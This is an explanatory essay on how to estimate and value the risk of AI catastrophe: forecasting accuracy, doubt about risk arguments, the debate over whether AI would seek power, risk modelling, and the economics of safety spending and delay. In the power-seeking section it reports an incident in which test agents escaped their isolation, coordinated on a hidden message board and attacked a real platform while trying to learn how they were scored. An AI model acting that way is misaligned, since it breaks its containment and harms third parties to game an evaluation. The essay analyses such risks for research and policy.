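Judgement can work well even with few close precedents. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded 13 days later. But the forecasters had new evidence every week and soon learned whether they were right.

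By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, describes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* how the forecasts compared with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends, or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

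Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
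| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This gives some reason to trust the AI experts, who were the more worried group, over the superforecasters. But one burst of progress in language models could have produced all four results, so they are not four separate tests. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

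The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. Short-term accuracy can show who understands the pace of AI progress, which is relevant to *A* in Bengio's formula, the chance that people will soon know how to build a cheap superhuman AI. Short-term accuracy reveals much less about whether such a system would cause a catastrophe.

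Waiting won't settle the matter either. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.6% chance that AI will not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the AI experts' median implies 97%. Survival would therefore barely favour one forecast over the other, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compare them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to 100%. It would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under a standard scoring rule, because the flaw affects only one question in 100, and only slightly.

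A forecaster's track record can reveal a gross tendency to overestimate rare disasters if an examiner concentrates on forecasts of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%, so the examiner would have good reason to suspect exaggeration. That still wouldn't show that the forecaster is wrong about AI, which may be unlike the other 300 cases. This lack of comparable cases is a stronger objection to judging AI forecasts by track record than the rarity of the events.

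### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates a risk gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The risk that people face also includes the chance that it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument behind the estimate is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

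Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The first half of the formula, for the case where the argument is sound, comes to slightly less than one in a billion. The second half, for the case where it is flawed, is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

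A more precise version of the same calculation would hardly change this total. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would lower it much more. If the second argument also had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be one in a million, and the total would fall to about one in 90 million.

The chance that the argument is wrong is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and a paper can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. For an argument about risk to hold, its background theory, model of the situation and arithmetic must all be good enough. If each has a 99% chance of being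 good enough, the chance that all three are is about 97%.

An argument that something is safe can't justify a risk estimate lower than the chance that the argument is wrong and disaster follows. Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, and it applies equally to arguments that AI could never be dangerous.

Ord and colleagues point out that the same doubt lowers a high estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 20% and is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed. The total is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1%, or 10.5%. Doubt roughly halves this estimate, whereas it multiplied the tiny one by 10,000. It changes a high estimate less because the total can't fall below P(X|A) × P(A). To bring 20% down to 0.1%, a critic would have to be at least 99.5% sure that the argument was flawed.

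The formula is meant for a probability produced by a particular argument. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are overall judgements, which ought to allow for error already, so applying the formula to them could count the same doubt twice. Someone must also supply a value for P(X|not A). As Narayanan and Kapoor observe, no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong, so that probability always comes from judgement.

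### Would AI seek power?

Critics can make more progress by examining the argument behind a probability than by disputing the number. The philosopher David Thorstad does this with one of the main arguments that people will lose control of AI. The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of curing cancer could both do more with money and computers, and neither could do anything if switched off. Advanced AI might therefore seek power whatever its final goals are, and take it from humanity.

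Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this argument treats three claims as one. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that many agents would seek power. The argument needs a much stronger claim, that they would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guaranteed escape, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. An AI might likewise value power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

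Defenders of the argument often reply that AI won't have such scruples because training will give it the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but argues that an AI that values green tea slightly too highly is no danger to anyone. Many examples of more serious errors come from very simple systems. One system, which earned rewards for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Language models have a much better grasp of what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

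This is weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may behave differently when it has a task to complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They broke into a real company's systems because it was useful for another goal, which supports Thorstad's middle claim, although the attack fell far short of disempowering humanity.

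Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room where it has more choices. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states favour entering the room, because it contains more states that could be the best one. Thorstad's counterexample replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most arrangements now favour Dreamland. Either this is a good prediction and there is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting arrangements is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that there are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but their number doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose one.

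In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends the power-seeking argument in reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and assumes almost nothing about which outcomes it wants. On several definitions of "wider", Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions.

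But sometimes neither position is clearly more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing its goals.

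This problem disappears when near-absolute power is available, because an agent with that much power can get almost anything it might want. Such power would tempt most agents unless they were already content or would have to give up too much to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument has little predictive value in a world with many strong competitors, but much more if one system has a good chance of overpowering everyone else.

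Tarsney's results show that part of the mathematics is still sound, but they don't address the point about the bank. Companies try to train AI to have particular goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the resulting goals will resemble ones picked at random. But Thorstad may be asking for too much by requiring that a wide range of agents be likely to seek catastrophic power. If companies run millions of agents, a few dangerous ones might be enough, provided that they are capable and nothing else stops them.

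Even if Thorstad is completely right, the critique lowers only *C* in Bengio's formula, so the risk of people misusing an obedient AI would remain.

### Building estimates from scenarios

A bare percentage is hard to check. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers should show the reasoning behind their estimates. Developers would first map the causal steps from a source of danger to actual harm, then estimate the likelihood of each step and the severity of the result. Most published estimates measure only what a model can do, which is one of the inputs. AISI's Zero Energy test, for instance, did not estimate how often anyone would attempt such an attack.

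Suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that someone uses AI to attempt an attack on a town's water supply, a 20% chance that the attempt gets into the network, a 30% chance that the staff fail to notice in time, and a 10% chance that the intruder can then take over the pumps. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of 0.3%. Unlike a single overall probability, this breakdown lets a critic dispute a particular step and lets the town see what it would gain from a night shift. If that cut the chance of missing an intruder from 30% to 3%, the total risk would fall by 90%.

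As with the answers to Bengio's questions, multiplying averages can mislead when the steps are related. For example, a badly run town may be both easier to break into and slower to notice a break-in. Touzet and colleagues note that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such connections.

They also looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. AI companies can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because they train AI instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work.

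A causal map can include only the dangers that somebody has thought of. To find more dangers, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, who decide what a risk should cost to insure, estimate the probability and damage of each. An event with a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year and a cost of $100 billion, for example, would have an expected cost of $200 million a year. Decision-makers would then combine the teams' results, and the teams would repeat the process as AI changed.

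The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 its terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible because a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each extra detail makes it less probable. An underwriter with no stake in the story might lower an alarming estimate as well as raise one that is too low.

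The car bomb is only a partial precedent, because insurers were asked to estimate its cost, not its likelihood. Underwriters who price hurricane insurance have decades of claims to learn from, and their companies lose money when they are wrong. They would have no past claims for an AI takeover, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Their estimates would be more useful for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage, because insurers have already paid claims for attacks that followed some of the same steps.

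## How much is it worth paying to reduce a small risk?

Governments routinely spend money to prevent deaths that may never happen. To decide whether to build a crash barrier, a transport department needs to estimate how many lives the barrier would save and know how much a saved life is worth. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death. In US policy it is about $10 million.

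Suppose each of the 10,000 people in a town would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, but that is not the price of any particular person's life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to find such figures. Economists can ask people what they would pay, or look at what people already pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

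The same arithmetic applies to AI. In a country of 335 million people, roughly the population of the United States, a programme that lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points prevents 335,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $3.35 trillion, or $10,000 per person. If the catastrophe would kill only one million people, the same programme prevents 1,000 expected deaths, which is worth $10 billion, or about $30 per person. Neither estimate counts the benefits to people in other countries or future generations.

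A programme's cost should be compared with the value of the reduction in risk, not the value of the whole risk, which can be large enough to make almost any budget look justified. If the United States faces a 1% chance of extinction, the whole risk comes to 3.35 million expected deaths, or $33.5 trillion at $10 million per death, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. But a $400 billion programme that only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99% achieves a reduction worth $335 billion, so it costs more than it is worth.

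### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this method to extinction caused by AI. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people stayed at home and businesses closed in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

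The comparison is loose because the 0.3% measures how deadly the pandemic was, while the benefit of the 4% was the deaths that the precautions prevented. Those deaths could amount to more or less than 0.3%. Jones also accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Jones bases a firmer argument on the value of a life. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year if the money removed the whole risk.

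Jones's model assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and half of that risk is unavoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would halve the avoidable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and giving it up is a greater sacrifice because people have less left to live on. Jones calculates that spending is worthwhile up to 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

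Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from 0% to 100%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

The answer is zero when the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. Jones's approximate condition for spending anything at all is:

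ξ × T × WTP > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), and T is the number of years of spending (10). WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3, so the baseline case passes easily. It would fail if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were one-fifth as effective.

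This condition seems to contain a mistake that makes the recommended shares much too high. Spending a year's GDP removes half of a risk that is worth 0.6 years' GDP to remove entirely, so it buys a benefit of 0.3 at a cost of 1. Spending for ten years instead of one raises the benefit up to tenfold and the cost tenfold, but the condition includes only the increase in benefit. The baseline result has the same problem. The country would spend a total of 1.58 years' GDP to remove two-thirds of a risk, when removing all of it would be worth only 0.6.

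When all ten years of costs are included, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 40 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the random runs would probably give zero too. The figures of 15.8% and 8.1% are therefore not a sound basis for policy, but this doesn't refute the general case for spending. Hubinger believes the initial risk is at least 10%, and at 10% the first dollar would buy about $4 of benefit. The baseline may also understate how effective spending would be, because the first few billion dollars could achieve far more per dollar than a budget the size of the whole economy.

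### Shulman and Thornley's programme

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one particular programme is worth its cost, rather than what share of GDP would be ideal. The programme aims to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Over ten years, the US government would fund measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion, including at most $10 billion for AI.

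Shulman and Thornley assume the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed five billion out of nine billion people, a given American would have a 5/9 chance of dying in it, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Governments give less weight to later benefits. Shulman and Thornley suppose the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which roughly halves it to $646 billion.

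Health economists use a different test, which is whether a treatment costs less than some threshold per quality-adjusted life year gained. One quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health. American researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000. Shulman and Thornley consider this figure out of date, and say that inflation and economic growth alone would raise it above $100,000.

| Assumptions | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
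|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | 0.1 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | 0.1 | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | 0.1 | $412 billion | $1.03 |
| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | 0.5 | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The programme only just passes the medical test. It would fail with the old threshold of $50,000, unless it cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

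Their estimate of the fall in risk is the weakest part of the argument. They judge that if we imagine an enormous number of worlds like this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which nobody can check. Their argument for pandemics is better, because a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and the last one cost the United States around $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost, even if no pandemic ever threatened civilisation.

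There is no such record for AI, but AI safety accounts for a small part of the cost. Under Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values for life and time, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

### How much safety does the money buy?

In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. Some of the difference is reasonable because their programme would mostly buy known protections against disease. Neither estimate comes from measurements, though, and a disagreement this large matters more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $12 million.

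Better estimates exist for some narrow measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts thought that, if AI let many non-experts make influenza virus, checking DNA orders and securing AI models would cut the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, these safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion at the American value of $10 million per life. A government could compare that with the cost of the safeguards without taking a view on extinction.

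The effect of spending on the risk of losing control of AI is much harder to estimate. Researchers don't yet know how to make a superhuman system safe, and it is unclear whether more funding would help them find out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about restrictions on AI development, some measures would increase the risk and so would not be worth paying for at any price.

Doubt about whether a programme will work lowers its value, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose a research programme has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.01 percentage points, which is still worth $335 billion for a country of 335 million people.

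### Can the value of a life stretch to extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices such as buying helmets and airbags, which protect people against tiny risks. The estimate may not apply to large risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to avoid a one in 10 chance, but most people don't have $1 million. The method is therefore more reliable for the sceptics' small probabilities than for Hubinger's 10%.

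It may also not apply when everyone could die at once. *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier's comment on Jones's paper, compares AI with asteroids, which could also cause human extinction. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid to test whether it could deflect a dangerous one. Chevalier puts the cost of America's asteroid defences at a generous $3 billion and guesses that they have halved the danger. Over ten years, that would save about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at about $750,000 each. Jones's method would justify spending ten times as much.

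Spending may be low because people care less about extinction than the sum of individual lives implies, or because they find very small probabilities hard to judge and so put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Chevalier offers both explanations, but the second fits better with a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, in which 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

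Countries also have an incentive to let others pay. Americans are only about 4% of the people protected by America's asteroid defences, yet few other countries outside Europe contribute. Shulman and Thornley suggest sharing the cost. On their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

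Adding up individual lives may undervalue preventing extinction. This method treats a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of people the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk is the same. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, notes that many people instinctively feel that these risks are not equivalent, and that this could justify more caution.

### The cost of waiting

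Safety can take time as well as money. If a government slows AI down, people wait longer for whatever good it does, which worries Hassabis. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. In his model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but first there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone. The highest chance worth accepting, shown in the table, depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

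| | AI only raises growth | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (slowly) | 35% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ = 3 (quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Economists usually assume that γ is above 1. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 7%, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. Longer lives make a much bigger difference. In Jones's example, halving death rates raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose. A 10% risk is therefore too high if AI only makes people rich, but may be worth taking if AI also doubles their life expectancy.

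*The A.I. Dilemma* models a choice between AI now and no AI at all. Someone who would accept a 4% risk to get AI should still prefer a 3% risk if lowering the risk requires little sacrifice. Houlden (2024) extends the model so that society can pause to work on safety and the economy can grow without AI, and finds that both changes weaken the case for accepting large risks.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studies how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He counts only people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal illness. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises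 life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The average does not show how the years are shared. If a launch killed 96% of people and gave each of the others 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, but few people would call that a success. Bostrom does not treat the thresholds as policy advice, and he then considers what happens if safety research lowers the risk over time.

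In that version, 2.5% of people die in each year before the launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points, but four-fifths of the 2.5% who die in that year would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years. If it starts at 1%, launching immediately is best unless safety improves extraordinarily fast, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for a year of deaths.

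This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to delay AI because of a small risk, but the model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, a third of the model's 2.5%. Bostrom derives that rate from average remaining life, as if people were equally likely to die at every age. With the real death rate, the best delay in the 20% example would be several years. New treatments would also take time to test and distribute, so many of the people who died during a delay would have died anyway.

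Bostrom tentatively advises developing superintelligence quickly but being ready to pause before deploying it widely, when researchers can study the real system and learn fastest. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

Many safety measures need not delay AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. If the company takes extra computing power for safety from customers, their service gets worse, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In the model, this reduces a 25% risk of catastrophe to 14%, which is within one percentage point of the result of the best policy Gan tested that also slows capability research. The size of the effect depends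 on assumptions about how well safety research works. Still, Bostrom's argument against long delays is not a reason to oppose measures like this one.

### What people spend now

Jones suggests spending at least 1% of US GDP on reducing the risk from AI. That is more than $310 billion a year, which Jones calls "way bigger than anything we're spending now", according to Gilson (2026).

It is hard to say how much bigger, because AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety research. Private donors are easier to track. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, and changes on its website suggest a rate of about $350 million a year in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. The three funders' totals come to nearly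 $500 million a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

The total also includes spending by other donors, governments and AI companies. Even if it is five times what these three funders give, it is less than 1% of the $310 billion. But Jones's minimum comes from the model with the apparent mistake, and it is doubtful that anyone could spend that much well. The $310 billion exceeds all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. At $1 million per researcher, it would pay for 310,000 researchers a year, though some of the money could go to computing power.

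Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI comes to only $1 billion a year over the decade, and private donors may already be approaching that. But the figure estimates what their proposals would cost the government, not the most that would be worth spending. The same method would support any further projects that reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.

Public funding has not always grown along with private giving. In September 2025 Chevalier observed that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk while maintaining the budget for asteroid defence. Private money may not be reliable either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of it comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies, and asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because money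 for AI safety would be worth much less then.

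## Do enormous stakes make even tiny probabilities decisive?

The calculations so far count mainly people alive today. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second kills only slightly more people, but Parfit thought it would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and a vast number of people might live after them. If those later lives count as much as present ones, far more than 8 billion lives are at stake.

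### The argument from future lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated the stakes by counting possible future lives. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, Earth could support 10¹⁶ (1 followed by 16 zeros) more lives of about a century each. If people settle other star systems and most minds run on computers, his lower estimate is 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰.

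Bostrom then considers a project that cuts the risk of existential catastrophe by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He equates this with saving a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. In *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader checks the sum by multiplying 10⁵⁰ by 10⁻²⁰ and gets 10³⁰, ten billion times as many. On either figure, the project has a higher expected value than ending malaria, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

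This argument assumes that future lives count fully, that a world with more good lives is better, and that expected value is still a sound guide when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. It also assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting long enough for those lives to exist. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants the other assumptions but disputes this one.

### Why a high risk shortens the future

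Thorstad starts with a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century if it survives it, which has probability 1 − *r*. It gets the value of the next century with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The future is therefore worth:

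*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999 centuries' worth.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, it gets this century and whatever follows, which together are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The project is therefore worth:

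*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on *r*, because a higher *r* makes the project more likely to save humanity but shortens the future it saves. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century. If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05*v*, compared with 0.5*v* for a 2% risk.

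This is a problem for anyone who combines Bostrom's argument with a high estimate of the risk. At a constant 10% risk per century, the chance of surviving for a million years is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸, which is too small for even 10⁵² possible lives to offset. Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than this one. If their value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in all directions, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 60 centuries like the present, which is a lot but far less than Bostrom's total.

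The risk still matters under Thorstad's result. Cutting it by 1% is worth 1% of a century, which is a year of life for everyone on Earth. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth about ten months of one person's life, if the population stays at 8 billion, and a small donation to a good health charity could do more. In this model, a project has to reduce the risk noticeably to compete with such charities.

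### A time of perils

The model changes completely if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. Suppose the risk falls to a lower level, *s*, in every later century. Surviving this one then secures a future worth *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*, and the project is worth:

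*f* × *r* × *v*/*s*

A project that lowers this century's risk from 10% to 9.9% has an *f* of 1%. Shulman and Thornley assumed the same fall of 0.1 percentage points for their programme. If the risk stays at 10% in later centuries, the project is worth 0.01*v*, or one year. If the risk drops to 0.01% in later centuries, the project is worth 10*v*, or a thousand years. A high risk now makes the project more valuable, provided that later risk is low.

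The dangerous period also has to be short. The table gives Thorstad's figures for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

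In the last column, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of ever reaching safety, so it hardly matters how safe the later centuries would be.

At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would last a million years on average. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is the same rate. Unless people also learn to prevent natural disasters, they could keep the total risk that low only by permanently eliminating almost all human-made risk, however much technology improved.

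Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague and tests one version of it. If all countries acted as one, they would consider the danger to everyone instead of only their own citizens. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make safety less than seven times as important to them, and the risk has to fall by a much larger factor. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a colony on Mars probably would not stop a machine that had taken over the Earth.

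Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this eventually drives the risk towards zero. But the model's risk comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. The result also requires societies to spend the right amount on safety, and each country has a reason to let others pay.

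Thorstad sets aside the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benevolent superintelligence with no rivals might permanently neutralise every other threat, and that it would be reasonable to assign a 5% or 10% chance to lasting safety from some source. The danger from AI may also come mainly during the transition to it and fall afterwards.

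*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) lists 18 claims that this route to safety may depend on, including that aligned AI can solve every other existential risk and keep it solved. Bernard doesn't assign probabilities to them, but if all 18 were necessary and independent, 90% confidence in each would give 15% confidence that all of them are true, and 75% in each would give about 0.6%. A system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years could also maintain a permanent dictatorship, which Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

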